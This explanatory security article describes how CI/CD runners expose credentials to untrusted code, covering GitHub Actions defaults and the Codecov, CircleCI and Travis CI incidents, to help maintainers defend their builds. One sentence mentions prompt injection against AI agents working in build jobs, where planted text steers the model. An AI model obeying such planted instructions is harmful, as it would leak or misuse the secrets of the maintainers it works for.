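# CI/CD runners as sandboxes for untrusted code: how credentials leaked, case by case

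## What a CI runner is and where its credentials sit

Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) is the automatic building, testing and publishing of software when its code changes. When a developer submits a change, a machine called a runner downloads the code, compiles it, runs the tests and reports the result. If the change is a new release, the CI/CD service often also publishes the package or installs it on the company's servers. Software teams rent this service from firms such as GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI, or run it on their own machines. A runner may be a physical computer, a virtual machine or a container (a lighter kind of separation, in which several workloads share one operating system).

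A runner executes code that its owner did not write, and it often holds the credentials the owner uses to publish software. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes three recent attack campaigns against projects that build on GitHub, each exploiting a different weakness.

### Why outsiders' code and publishing keys share a machine

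A build system has to run a change to test it. Tests and build scripts are programs, and whoever edits them decides what they do. Some packages also carry install scripts, which a package manager such as npm (the standard one for JavaScript) can run automatically during installation. GitHub warns maintainers in *Securely using pull_request_target* that even configuration files can run an attacker's commands, and that this can happen without any obvious build step.

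Much of this code comes from people the maintainers have never met. Some of it arrives as proposed changes, and much more arrives as dependencies, the packages a project uses, which have dependencies of their own.

Plain text can also turn into code. If a project's automation pastes the title of a proposed change into a shell script, a title with the right punctuation can end the intended command and begin another. GitHub advises passing such text through an environment variable so that the shell treats it as data. AI agents that work inside build jobs have introduced a variant called prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in text the model will read, to get the model to follow them.

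A build system that publishes packages needs a credential because a package registry accepts a new version only from someone who can prove they have the right to publish it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* explains that workflows also often deploy software to cloud providers such as AWS or Azure, and must present a credential each time they do. Tests sometimes need credentials too, for instance to download components from a private registry. A project could run its tests and publish its packages on separate services, but using one service for both is more convenient. The separation between testing and publishing then depends on how the maintainers have configured each job.

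### One job, from pull request to clean-up

GitHub Actions is the CI service built into GitHub, the code-hosting site. It runs workflows, which are files of tasks kept in the repository with the code. A workflow contains jobs, and each job runs on one runner as a sequence of steps. A step is either a shell command or an action, which is a reusable step, usually written by a third party, that the workflow fetches by name and version.

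A small public software library might have a workflow that runs its tests on every proposed change. A stranger can copy the repository, fix a bug in the copy (called a fork) and propose the fix to the original project. This proposal is called a fork pull request, and anyone can send one to a public project.

GitHub responds by raising a `pull_request` event in the library's own repository. A maintainer may have to approve the run if the stranger has never contributed before, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub then makes a trial merge of the proposal with the library's code and takes the workflow file from the merged version. The stranger therefore controls both the code under test and the file that lists the job's steps, and could replace the tests with his own commands. Because GitHub expects this, it gives the job weak credentials.

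A hosted runner is a machine that the CI service supplies, while a self-hosted runner is one that the user supplies and has to secure. GitHub starts a new virtual machine for every hosted runner except its smallest, single-processor model, which is a container on a shared virtual machine. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, Linux and macOS jobs can get administrator rights inside the virtual machine without a password, and Windows jobs run as administrator from the start.

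Before the job begins, GitHub also creates a GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential that lets the job act on the repository, for example by downloading code, posting a comment or, if its permissions allow, pushing a commit. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on a hosted runner. To set the token's permissions, GitHub starts with the repository's default, then applies the settings in the workflow file, then those of the individual job. Finally, according to GitHub's documentation, it reduces any write permission to read-only if the pull request came from a fork, unless an administrator has turned that protection off. Because this step comes last, whoever opened the pull request cannot undo it by editing the workflow file.

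In GitHub Actions, a secret is a credential that maintainers store with the CI service and that GitHub passes to jobs that reference it by name. The stranger's job can reference a secret, but it receives only the read-only token.

Then the job's steps run, usually starting with `actions/checkout`, GitHub's own action for copying the repository's code onto the runner. Other steps install the dependencies and run the tests. All the steps in a job share a file system, so if one step alters a file, later steps get the altered version. Nothing isolates a publishing command in the fifth step from a third-party action in the second.

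While the job runs, the runner sends its output to GitHub as a log, which outsiders can read if the project is public. When the job ends, closing steps delete some of the files that actions left behind, the token expires, and GitHub discards the machine. A runner that lasts only one job is called ephemeral. A persistent runner keeps its state and takes further jobs, so an intruder in one job can wait for the next. After an ephemeral runner is gone, the log and any caches and artifacts the job saved remain in GitHub's storage, and anything the code sent elsewhere over the network also survives.

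### Where code in the job can read a credential

Now suppose a maintainer starts a similar job to publish a release, and the job holds the registry key. A malicious install script in one of the dependencies can search several places for the key.

The easiest place to find credentials is the environment, the set of named values that a process receives when it starts and passes on to the processes it starts. Workflows commonly give secrets to programs this way, and GitHub's *Compromised runners* points out that a single standard command prints them all. A workflow's author can limit the exposure by setting the variable for one step instead of the whole job.

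Credentials can also sit in files on disk. If an author writes a secret directly into a command in the workflow, the runner saves a shell script containing the value to disk. The user's home directory may hold credentials from an earlier login. `actions/checkout` also saves the GITHUB_TOKEN so that later steps can use it. According to the notes to a code change titled *Set persist-credentials*, version 4 of the action stores the token in the repository's own Git configuration file, and version 6 stores it in a separate temporary file. In both versions, the token stays on disk until the clean-up after the job, unless the author has told the action not to save it. A secret passed to a program as a command-line argument also appears in the machine's list of running processes, where other programs on the machine can read it.

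The runner program's memory is harder to read and holds more, because the program needs the secrets to pass them to the steps and mask them in the log. GitHub removes from memory the secrets that neither the workflow nor its actions refer to, but concedes that a determined attacker can harvest the rest, including the GITHUB_TOKEN. Administrator rights make this practical, since an administrator can read the memory of other processes. Setting a variable for only one step therefore protects it less than it appears to. GitHub's documentation is not entirely clear about how much is at risk. Its security practices page goes further than the statement about memory, saying that a compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository. Maintainers would do well to plan for that broader exposure.

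Caches and artifacts carry files out of a job. An artifact is a file that a job saves for people or later jobs to use, such as a finished program. If a job uploads its whole working directory after running version 4 of `actions/checkout`, the artifact includes the GITHUB_TOKEN, and whoever downloads it can use the token until the job ends. A build cache holds files, typically downloaded dependencies, that one job saves and later jobs restore to save time. GitHub shares caches by branch, regardless of workflow or job, and a fork's pull request can restore them, so GitHub's *Dependency caching* tells maintainers never to put a secret in one. An attacker can also plant a poisoned cache for a release job to restore. Since June 2026, GitHub has given most jobs that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the main branch's cache (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026).

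On a cloud machine, credentials may also be available from the provider's metadata service, which a virtual machine can query at a fixed internal address to look up facts about itself. If the machine's owner has attached a cloud role to it, the service can return working credentials for that role, and ordinarily any process on the machine can request them. GitHub tells owners of self-hosted runners to check whether the machine can reach the AWS or Azure metadata service. This matters less on a GitHub-hosted runner, because the machine belongs to GitHub and does not normally carry a role from the project's own account.

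The last place is a service that issues credentials on request. An OpenID Connect (OIDC) token, named for the identity standard it follows, is a short-lived signed statement of a job's identity, which a cloud provider or package registry exchanges for temporary access. The maintainers first tell the provider which jobs to trust. During the job, a step requests the token from GitHub and presents it to the provider. The provider checks the token's contents, called claims, against the maintainers' conditions and, if they match, returns a credential that lasts only for the job. The claims listed in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* include the repository, the branch, the event that started the run and whether the runner is hosted or self-hosted. The sample token in GitHub's documentation expires five minutes after it is issued.

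This is an improvement because there is no long-lived key in storage to steal, but it does not protect against malicious code running inside the job. The job needs the `id-token: write` permission, which, according to GitHub, only lets it request the token and does not let it modify any resource. Any step in the job can make that request, so a malicious install script does not need to find a stored key if it can get a fresh credential the same way the legitimate publishing step does. The provider probably can't tell the two apart, because the token's claims describe the job and both run in the same job.

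### Why masking does not help

Before the runner sends a job's output to GitHub, it searches the text for the values of the job's secrets and replaces each match with asterisks. The programs in the job still receive the real values, which they need to log in to services such as a package registry.

Masking therefore guards against accidents, such as a tool that prints its settings in an error message. It relies largely on exact matches, so it can miss even an accidental leak if a program has encoded the secret, split it or embedded it in a larger block of data. GitHub recommends registering every derived value as a separate secret, and deleting the log and rotating the credential (replacing it and revoking the old one) if a secret still appears unmasked. An attacker can exploit the same gaps deliberately, which is why GitHub calls redaction "not a true security boundary".

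An attacker can also send the secret to his own server instead of printing it to the log. On its hosted runners, GitHub blocks a list of cryptocurrency mining pools and known malicious sites but otherwise leaves the internet open, because builds need to download things. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends egress filtering, which limits the addresses a runner may contact. GitHub has announced its own firewall for this purpose, and Datadog Security Labs reported in June that it was due towards the end of 2026.

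### Protecting the host and protecting the secret

When people call a runner a sandbox, the word covers two different protections. A virtual machine separates the job from the host computer and from other customers' jobs. If code in the job wrecks the virtual machine, GitHub loses nothing, because it was going to discard that machine anyway. For a company that runs code from millions of strangers, this isolation matters most.

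The maintainers have a different worry, because their registry key is inside the virtual machine with the hostile code, and the machine's isolation doesn't separate the two. GitHub says code on its hosted runners has no way to "gain access to more information than was placed in this environment" at the start, but the registry key is part of what GitHub placed there.

A hosted runner protects the host, and it protects the next job by running it on a new machine. It does not protect a secret from other code in the same job, and a stronger virtual machine would not change that. Protecting the secret requires controlling which job receives it and what else runs in that job. Self-hosted runners are worse because they don't guarantee a clean machine and may be inside a company's network. GitHub advises that public projects should almost never use them.

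### The default rule for pull requests, and whom it trusts

GitHub makes the most important of those decisions by default. A job that starts from a fork's pull request gets a read-only token and no secrets. The stranger can run any code he likes in that job, but on a hosted runner he will find almost nothing to steal. The token does not let him change the repository, and on a public project it lets him read little that he could not read anyway. GitHub applies the same restrictions to pull requests from Dependabot, its bot for proposing dependency updates. This is sensible because the updates bring in new code from outside, even though the bot itself is trustworthy.

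Jobs that trusted users start are another matter. GitHub's current documentation gives these rights for the common triggers:

| Trigger | Source of the workflow file | Rights of the GITHUB_TOKEN | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork or from Dependabot | trial merge of the pull request | read-only | none |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the same repository | trial merge of the pull request | as configured, may include write | available |
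| `push` | the commit pushed | as configured, may include write | available |
| `release` | the tagged commit | as configured, may include write | available |
| `schedule` | the default branch | as configured, may include write | available |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | the default branch | as configured, may include write | available |
| `pull_request_target` | the default branch | as configured, may include write | available |

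Outsiders can set off the triggers in the last two rows by commenting on a public project or sending it a pull request. GitHub considers this safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code from the default branch. If a maintainer sets up a `pull_request_target` job to fetch and run the proposed code instead, the outsider gains the project's rights. A pull request that exploits this mistake is called a pwn request.

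GitHub states that anyone with write access to a repository can in effect read all its secrets. They can push a branch with a workflow that reads them. Maintainers can protect some secrets by attaching them to a protected environment, so that a job receives them only after a reviewer approves the job. Without that step, an attacker who steals one collaborator's account with write access can get the secrets.

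The damage depends on which credentials the maintainers have stored. Since the GITHUB_TOKEN works on a single repository, projects that need to reach several often add a personal access token (PAT), a longer-lived credential with the rights of a user or service account. The older "classic" PAT gives access to all of its owner's personal repositories and every repository the owner can reach in their organisations. GitHub says never to use classic tokens in a workflow, and recommends a key or token limited to specific repositories instead.

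The default rule also leaves a large gap. It sorts jobs by the event and by where the pull request came from, but does not consider who wrote the code they run. A job triggered by a maintainer's push may hold every key the project owns, and it still installs packages and fetches actions from outsiders. A workflow usually names an action by a version tag, which anyone who gains control of the action's repository can move to different code. Pinning, which means naming a dependency by the hash of its exact content, prevents that substitution, but the pinned code still has access to everything the job holds.

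## Codecov, 2021: a vendor's script copies the job's environment

Codecov is a company that measures code coverage, the share of a program's source code that its automated tests run. The tests generate coverage data on the runner, and in 2021 a shell script called the Bash Uploader often sent that data to Codecov's servers. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the script identified the CI service it was running on, gathered the coverage reports and uploaded them. For two months that year, an altered version also sent the job's environment variables to an unknown third party.

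### A fresh download in every build

Codecov gave its customers a single line to put in their workflow files. The line downloaded a script from Codecov's website and passed it straight to the shell, so every build ran whatever file the website returned. Customers had no copy to maintain, which mattered because Codecov was "always pushing updates to the script", as Hu (2021) writes in *Validating the Bash Script on CI*, a post on Codecov's blog.

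Codecov also offered ready-made steps for GitHub Actions, CircleCI and Bitrise that relied on the same script. A maintainer who used one might not have known about the download, since the command was not in the workflow file. Pinning Codecov's GitHub Action would not have helped, because the pinned code still fetched the current script when it ran.

This arrangement let Codecov change the code that ran inside its customers' build jobs at any time, without asking them. Anyone else who could overwrite that file could do the same.

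### From a Docker image to the uploader

Besides its online service, Codecov distributed a version that customers could run on their own machines, as a public Docker image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run as a container). Docker builds an image in layers, each recording the files that one build instruction added or changed. If one instruction copies a key into the image and a later one deletes it, the key is absent from the running container but remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who downloads the image can extract it.

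Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the breach to an intermediate layer of this kind. The attacker extracted from it an HMAC key, a secret that a program uses to sign requests to a storage service. The key belonged to a service account on Google Cloud Storage, where Codecov kept the Bash Uploader, and let the attacker overwrite the script. Customers downloaded the altered file directly from there.

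The attacker added one line that sent the repository's address and every environment variable to an outside server each time the script ran. The line discarded errors, so the build continued even if the server did not respond.

The security company Rapid7, also a victim, later looked up the server in its records of internet-wide scans. Rapid7's *Securing the Supply Chain* dates the first collection server to about 1 February. The attacker had set it to redirect visitors to Codecov's own website, so an engineer who opened the unfamiliar address in a browser would have seen a familiar site. A second server appeared around 7 March and imitated Codecov's Google hosting more closely.

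### What the added line could read

Programs inherit environment variables from the process that started them, so every command in a build step gets the same set. The operating system has no rule that gives the registry key to the publishing tool but withholds it from the coverage script.

The attacker therefore did not need administrator rights, a flaw in the runner, or access to another program's memory. The uploader normally read the environment to identify the CI service. Masking did not protect the values because they never passed through the log.

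What the attacker received depended on what each customer had put in the job's environment. Barnard and Condon's *Codecov Discloses Supply Chain Compromise*, written for Rapid7, lists cloud keys, deploy keys, passwords and authentication tokens among the possibilities. A maintainer who had set a publishing key as a variable for the whole job exposed it to the coverage script. The added line would not have copied a key set only for the publishing step, or a credential stored in a file. The repository address was probably useful too, because with it the attacker knew where to try a stolen GitHub token.

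### The customer who compared hashes

The attacker first altered the script on 31 January 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate periods between then and 1 April when the malicious version was in place. The gaps may have come from Codecov's own updates, which would have replaced the altered file until the attacker changed it again.

On the morning of 1 April, a customer reported that the SHA-256 hash of the script he had downloaded did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. A SHA-256 hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.

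The mismatch proved that Codecov's website was serving a different file from the one whose hash Codecov had published. Codecov still had to investigate who had changed the file and what the change did. The check worked because the script was in Google storage and the hashes were on GitHub, where the attacker's key did not work. If Codecov had kept the hashes next to the script, the attacker could probably have replaced both, which is why Rapid7 advises vendors to store them separately.

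Two months and 108 windows passed before anyone reported a mismatch, so very few customers can have been checking the script's hash. Codecov concedes that it had not properly documented how to do so. Frequent updates also made checking awkward, because a customer could not keep comparing against one saved hash. Instead of running the documented one-line command, the customer had to save the script to a file, read its version number, fetch the hashes for that version, and compare them before running the script.

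Even experienced programmers ran the script without verifying it. On 29 April, two weeks after the disclosure, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI*, a report to the developers of the Python language, that Python's own builds were still doing this. Codecov's GitHub Action had not verified the script either. According to Codecov's *Releases*, the company added the check in version 1.4.0, after the breach.

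Automatic checks sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. Lightrun's *Action failed* reproduces an issue from a user of the new version, whose build had stopped with a warning to contact Codecov's security team although the script's hash was correct. The published list included a second file, which made the comparison fail. In April 2026, an integrity check blocked uploads to Codecov for about 20 minutes because the company had re-published some releases, according to the status notice in Pingoru's *Integrity verification on the CLI/Action is failing and blocking uploads to Codecov* (2026).

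### Two weeks in which the stolen keys still worked

Codecov repaired the script on 1 April and told the public on 15 April. It attributed the delay to the complexity of the investigation, which involved outside forensic analysts and federal investigators, and to its wish to give customers accurate information.

Repairing the script stopped further collection, but the stolen credentials stayed valid until their owners revoked them, and most owners did not yet know they needed to. Mercari (2021), a Japanese online marketplace, found that someone had used its stolen credentials on GitHub several times from 31 January, and then intensively between 13 and 18 April. Mercari began revoking credentials on 16 April, the day after the disclosure. It could probably have started two weeks earlier if Codecov had told it sooner.

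An earlier announcement would not have reached everybody, though. The cyber insurer Coalition had already stopped using Codecov and received no private warning. Coalition's *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach* says that an attacker cloned (copied in full) some of its repositories on 12 April. GitHub linked the activity to a read-only token that Codecov had used to reach Coalition's account, and which Coalition had left working. Coalition learned of this on 22 April, when GitHub contacted it, a week after the news was public.

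### Confirmed harm, and estimates

In most of the confirmed cases, the attacker used a stolen token to copy private source code from GitHub, along with anything sensitive that people had left in it. Rapid7 had used the Bash Uploader on only one CI server, which built internal tools for its service that monitors customers' networks. Rapid7 (2021) reported that an outsider had still accessed a small subset of the source repositories for those tools, which contained internal credentials and alert data about some customers. It found no changes to the code and no access to its products.

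Mercari lost the most personal data of the companies that published figures. Its repositories held 17,085 records of payments to users, with names and bank account numbers, as well as data on employees and business partners. Mercari had rules against keeping such data on GitHub. After a longer investigation, it put the total at 27,927 records and said it had found no misuse of them.

Other companies reported smaller losses. Twilio, which sells communications software, found a small number of customers' email addresses in the cloned repositories. The data-streaming company Confluent reported read-only access to its private repositories, and so did the software maker monday.com in a stock-market filing, according to Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021).

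The exposure at HashiCorp was different because it involved a key for signing software releases. HashiCorp makes software for managing servers and cloud accounts, and it signs the list of hashes that accompanies each download so that customers can tell a genuine release from a forgery. HashiCorp (2021) disclosed that the private signing key had been in an environment variable of a build pipeline that ran the Codecov script. An attacker with the key could have signed a list of hashes for malicious programs, but would still have had to get those programs to customers, for instance by breaking into the release site. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had used the key. It replaced the key, re-signed its existing releases and issued new versions of Terraform, its best-known tool, which checks such signatures automatically.

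These are companies' accounts of their own breaches, and the companies had an obvious interest in reassuring customers. "No evidence of misuse" is also weaker than proof that none occurred. The accounts are still more reliable than the published counts of affected customers. Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) attributed its figure to unnamed investigators. Confluent put the number above 1,000 without giving a source. In mid-May, The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code* counted four companies that had admitted a breach, but it omitted Coalition, which had already published its report.

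The true number of victims is probably well above the handful of public admissions, since a company that lost only source code may have had no duty to disclose it. Codecov's customer list would overstate the number, because some customers used other upload tools, ran no build during any of the 108 windows, or had nothing worth stealing in the job. In *codecov bash uploader security update*, a maintainer replying to jeromedockes thought the workflow in question had no access to secrets. The software company WSO2 used Codecov on certain public repositories and kept sensitive private ones away from it. WSO2's *Codecov supply chain breach* lists the company as impacted, with no evidence of compromise.

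### Whether Codecov's remedies would have worked

Codecov revoked the stolen key, replaced its other production keys and rebuilt its public Docker images. It now either squashes the images, which merges the layers so that deleted files disappear, or builds them in several stages and copies only the finished product into the published image. Either method would have kept the attacker from getting the key, which by Codecov's account would have prevented the breach. Neither method protects keys that leak in other ways or fixes old images that people have already downloaded, so Codecov also needed to revoke the key.

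The company also built a tool that records when each key was created and where it is used, and enforces regular rotation. Rotation would have helped only if Codecov had replaced the storage key before the attacker tried it. Rapid7 suggests a more direct barrier, accepting a key only from known network addresses, which would have stopped the attacker from using it anywhere else. Codecov chose to alert its staff whenever the uploader changes. An alert cannot prevent the first alteration, but it could have cut the time to detection from two months to hours, if staff could tell the attacker's changes from the company's own frequent ones.

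The largest change was a new uploader, a program that Codecov signs and whose hash customers can verify. An attacker who can write to the storage but lacks the signing key cannot produce a file that passes verification. If Codecov's customers had run such a check in January 2021, the altered file would have failed it in the first build. This protection depends on keeping the signing key secure, and HashiCorp had kept its own signing key in a build job that also used the Codecov script.

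In *Security*, an issue filed against the new GitHub Action, the developer mhils (2021) pointed out that the action still downloaded the uploader at run time, so pinning the action did not pin the code that would run. By his count, the new program used 689 outside modules from 387 maintainers, or 64 modules from 100 maintainers without the development tools. If one of those maintainers added malicious code, or somebody misused Codecov's key, the signature would be valid and his builds would "happily execute it". He asked Codecov to write the expected hash into the action itself. A Codecov employee replied that users could already choose a fixed version, but mhils answered that without a hash this still meant trusting the download site.

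That criticism is still sound. A signature shows that the file came from someone holding Codecov's key, but not that it is the same file the customer used last time, which a pinned hash would show. Third-party actions referenced by a movable version label have the same weakness. Version 7 of Codecov's action, current in June 2026, downloads the key for checking signatures at run time from an account on the identity service Keybase, so the check also depends on that account.

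None of these measures reduced what the uploader could read. Codecov could not have done that on its own, because each customer decides what goes into the job's environment. Rapid7 recommends giving every job its own credential with only the permissions that job needs, which would have limited the damage at companies where one token gave access to many repositories.

A customer could also have uploaded the coverage report from a separate job, by saving the report as an artifact and starting a second runner that held no other credentials. The altered script would still have run there, but it would have sent the attacker only the repository address and perhaps an upload token for coverage reports.

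## CircleCI, 2022–2023: secrets stolen from the service that stores them

In December 2022, a thief broke into CircleCI, which stores the secrets its customers' builds need, and copied them from its databases. A Codecov customer could have limited its losses by keeping valuable keys out of the job that ran the coverage script, but that precaution would not have protected CircleCI's customers, because the thief never entered their jobs.

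A CI service has to give each job the real secret, so it must store secrets in a form it can turn back into the original. It can't store them only as one-way hashes, as a website can with passwords, because a hash only lets it check whether a value matches.

### From an engineer's laptop to the customer databases

CircleCI (2023) traces the breach to 16 December 2022, when malware infected an engineer's laptop and the company's antivirus software missed it. The engineer used single sign-on, which opens many internal systems with one login. That login required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. After a login like this, the browser keeps a session cookie, a value it sends with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The malware stole this cookie, which let the attacker pose as the engineer from another computer without passing the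 two-factor check.

The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, the systems that serve customers. The attacker used this privilege to reach some of CircleCI's databases, and CircleCI believes the attacker explored them on 19 December. On 22 December the attacker stole customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI has no record of the attacker in its production systems after that day.

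### Why encryption did not protect the copies

CircleCI had encrypted all the stolen data at rest (in storage), which protects it if someone steals a disk or copies a database without the key. But CircleCI's software had to decrypt secrets whenever a job needed them, so a running program held the encryption keys, and the attacker extracted the keys from that program. An administrator on a runner can similarly read secrets from the runner program's memory, but CircleCI's keys could decrypt the secrets of many customers.

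CircleCI says only that the keys potentially gave the attacker access to the encrypted data, but there is some evidence that the attacker did decrypt it. Daniel Hückmann, a security engineer, had stored a decoy AWS key in his CircleCI account to alert him if anybody tried to use it. *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023) reports that Hückmann received an alert on 27 December and that the attacker had probably triggered it. If so, the attacker had decrypted at least some of the secrets within five days of the theft and had started trying to use them.

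### Six days from the first report to the warning

On 29 December, a customer told CircleCI about suspicious activity involving the customer's GitHub OAuth token. An OAuth token lets one service act on a user's account at another, and CircleCI held these tokens to work with customers' code on GitHub. The next day, CircleCI learned that someone had stolen the customer's token. On 31 December it began replacing all customers' GitHub tokens, although it says it did not yet know whether the theft affected other customers.

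By 4 January, CircleCI had worked out how the attacker got in. It closed the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC that day, 19 days after the infection, and cut off production access for nearly all other employees two hours later. By 22:30 it had replaced every production machine the attacker might have reached. Four hours later, on the evening of 4 January in California, it told customers to rotate every secret they had stored with it.

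CircleCI had a reason to replace the machines first, since customers who rotated their secrets earlier might have stored the new ones in a system the attacker could still read. But customers could have revoked their old keys without storing new ones, although this would have stopped their builds. The stolen cloud keys kept working while customers waited. CircleCI was still faster than Codecov, which had taken two weeks to tell the public, and it warned customers nine days before it finished its incident report.

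### What CircleCI could revoke and what only customers could

CircleCI could cancel the tokens it had issued itself, and it could replace the tokens for code-hosting sites with those sites' help. Its incident report gives the times:

| Credential | Who replaced or revoked it | When the work finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Project API tokens, for controlling CircleCI | CircleCI | 5 January, 03:26 |
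| Personal API tokens, for the same purpose | CircleCI | 6 January, 05:00 |
| OAuth tokens for Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting site | CircleCI and Atlassian | 6 January, 10:15, after about three and a half hours |
| OAuth tokens for GitHub | CircleCI | 7 January, 07:30, after a week |
| Cloud keys, registry keys, signing keys and other stored secrets | each customer | different for each customer |

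The GitHub tokens took a week partly because GitHub limits how many requests a program can send in a given time, though it had raised the limit for CircleCI.

CircleCI could not revoke a customer's AWS key, because only the account's owner can do that. At CircleCI's request, AWS emailed customers a list of their keys that might have leaked, finishing on 12 January. In *CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023), CircleCI's chief technology officer told customers to replace each key "at the source", meaning in the system it opens. Deleting a key from CircleCI does not disable the thief's copy, and may leave the customer without a record of which keys to revoke.

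Many customers did not know what they had stored. On 5 January, CircleCI published a tool for listing secrets, and in March it extended the tool to find those that its website might not show, such as variables belonging to renamed or deleted projects. Until then, a customer who had replaced every secret the website showed could have missed some. Grafana Labs (2023), which makes monitoring software, had stopped building with CircleCI but found two of its signing keys still in its CircleCI account.

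The UK Ministry of Justice runs a shared cloud platform whose teams used CircleCI to deploy their applications. Each application had its own area of the platform, which CircleCI reached through a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. Some of these accounts could read every secret in their area, and some teams had shared accounts between areas, so the platform's staff decided to replace every secret in use on the platform, including many that had never been in CircleCI. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives a repair time of 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about four weeks.

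Smaller organisations struggled too. *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) describes a fast-growing company that had no system for rotating secrets. It shut down all its build pipelines to replace them and spent a few days building such a system. Even a thorough clean-up can miss a token, as happened to Trivy, a security scanner, in 2026.

### Signing keys that nobody could safely revoke at once

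The hardest keys to replace were those that software makers use to sign their releases, because users' computers already trusted them. HashiCorp had lost a signing key in the Codecov breach less than two years earlier and had since kept others in CircleCI. According to *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023), HashiCorp revoked its Windows key on 5 January without breaking anything. Its Windows programs carry a trusted timestamp, so Windows can tell that they were signed before the revocation.

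HashiCorp could not do the same with its Apple certificate, because every program signed with it would have stopped opening. It began signing with a new certificate on 23 January, gave users 90 days to download new versions, and revoked the old certificate and its old Linux key on 24 April. If the thief had those keys, he or she could have used them for more than three months after the warning. HashiCorp watched for misuse and planned to revoke them early if it suspected any.

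The database company InfluxData (2023) followed a similar timetable, introducing a new Linux key in January and planning to revoke the old one in late April. The monitoring company Datadog (2023) had stored an old signing key in CircleCI together with its passphrase, so the passphrase offered no protection if both were stolen. Datadog's customers had to check their Linux machines one by one and remove the key from any that still trusted it. Grafana Labs replaced one of its two keys and stopped signing the packages that used the other, because it had found that few users checked those signatures.

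These companies reported no sign that anyone had misused their keys. As with HashiCorp's key in 2021, an attacker would also have needed a way to deliver forged packages. InfluxData and Datadog both said their official download sites were intact, so the delays were probably a reasonable risk. The risk would have been much greater if CircleCI had also held the credentials for publishing to those sites.

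### What "fewer than 5" customers means

When CircleCI published its incident report on 13 January, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. The company said it could not tell whether the thief had used the stolen secrets. Someone who copies a key from CircleCI can try it on AWS or GitHub from anywhere, and any trace would appear in the customer's records with those services rather than in CircleCI's.

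The figure therefore includes only customers who had detected misuse and told CircleCI within nine days of the warning. It excludes customers who were still investigating or chose not to report misuse, as well as any later use of keys that their owners hadn't replaced.

Break-ins were hard to detect because the attacker was using valid credentials. CircleCI first told customers to check their logs from 21 December, and later moved the date back to 16 December. It also published eight network addresses the attacker had used, and suggested checking GitHub's logs for unexpected downloads of whole repositories. A customer without such logs could not have determined whether it had been broken into. The count is good evidence that some thefts led to further break-ins, but weak evidence of how many.

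### Travis CI, 2021: secrets handed to the wrong builds

Fifteen months earlier, a rival service, Travis CI, had exposed its customers' secrets without anyone breaking into it. Travis CI was popular with open-source projects and, like GitHub, was supposed to withhold secrets from builds of fork pull requests. *Secure Environment Variables Now Available in Pull Requests* (Sarnacki, 2013), a post on the company's blog, had set out this rule.

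Travis CI broke this rule for certain builds from 3 to 10 September 2021, according to *CVE-2021-41077* (2021), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). During that time, anyone could copy a public repository, propose a change and read the original project's secrets in the resulting build. The service shared the secrets regardless of what the customer's configuration file specified.

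The volunteers of conda-forge, who build packages for the Conda package manager, noticed the flaw on 9 September, when one of them saw that builds of pull requests from forks were uploading packages to the project's download channel. *Travis CI Security Incident* (Becker, 2021) reports that the volunteers knew of no attack. Ordinary builds had apparently received upload credentials that they should not have had, and used them as programmed.

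Conda-forge suspended Travis CI's access, replaced its tokens and withdrew the packages that had come from pull requests, though Becker was not completely sure the project had found them all. The flaw had exposed the tokens of about 70 of its package repositories, but not the one for the main channel. Conda-forge also changed its build tool to help prevent accidental uploads from pull requests. This second check does not depend on Travis CI, but it would not stop a stranger from printing a token if Travis CI supplied one again.

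### The dispute over Travis CI's disclosure

Felix Lange, a software developer for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had found the flaw on 7 September. His team lead, Péter Szilágyi, said they told Travis CI within the hour and it only advised them to rotate their keys. InfoQ's *Travis CI Vulnerability Potentially Leaked Customer Secrets* (2021) reports him saying that the company silently fixed the problem on 10 September, after three days of pressure. Travis CI published a bulletin the following Monday, according to The Register's *Travis CI quietly fixed a bug that exposed secret keys* (2021).

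In that bulletin, Travis CI claimed to have updated its servers on 3 September to resolve the issue. This is hard to believe, since conda-forge was still seeing the leak on 9 September and its logs showed that the leak had started around the 3rd.

In the bulletin, Travis CI also stressed that the secrets were still encrypted in its database. Szilágyi told The Register that the service decrypts the secrets when a build starts and passes them to the build as environment variables, so the encryption helped Travis CI's customers as little as it would later help CircleCI's. Travis CI said it had found no evidence of misuse. It advised customers to rotate their secrets "on a regular basis", which a maintainer could easily have read as routine advice instead of a warning to act that day.

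Since March 2022, Travis CI has required maintainers to opt in to sharing secrets with forks for each repository. Customers still depend on the service to apply that setting correctly.

### Keeping fewer secrets in the central store

One stolen session at CircleCI exposed the customers of the entire service. A similar breach had happened in April 2022 at Heroku, a company that hosts applications. Gergely quotes Heroku's notice telling customers that an intruder had downloaded their stored GitHub tokens and, from another database, the secrets they had set for Heroku's CI service. Heroku discovered the theft of the CI secrets more than a month later.

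Customers can't secure the provider's database, but they can store fewer secrets in it. CircleCI recommended OIDC tokens, which would have left no long-lived cloud keys there to steal. Cloud providers would still rely on CircleCI to vouch for each job, so a thief who stole CircleCI's signing key could forge tokens until CircleCI replaced that one key. OIDC protects much less against malicious code inside the job, as the 2024 attack on the Python project Ultralytics showed. It also replaces only keys used to log in to services, not package-signing keys like those HashiCorp and Datadog had stored.

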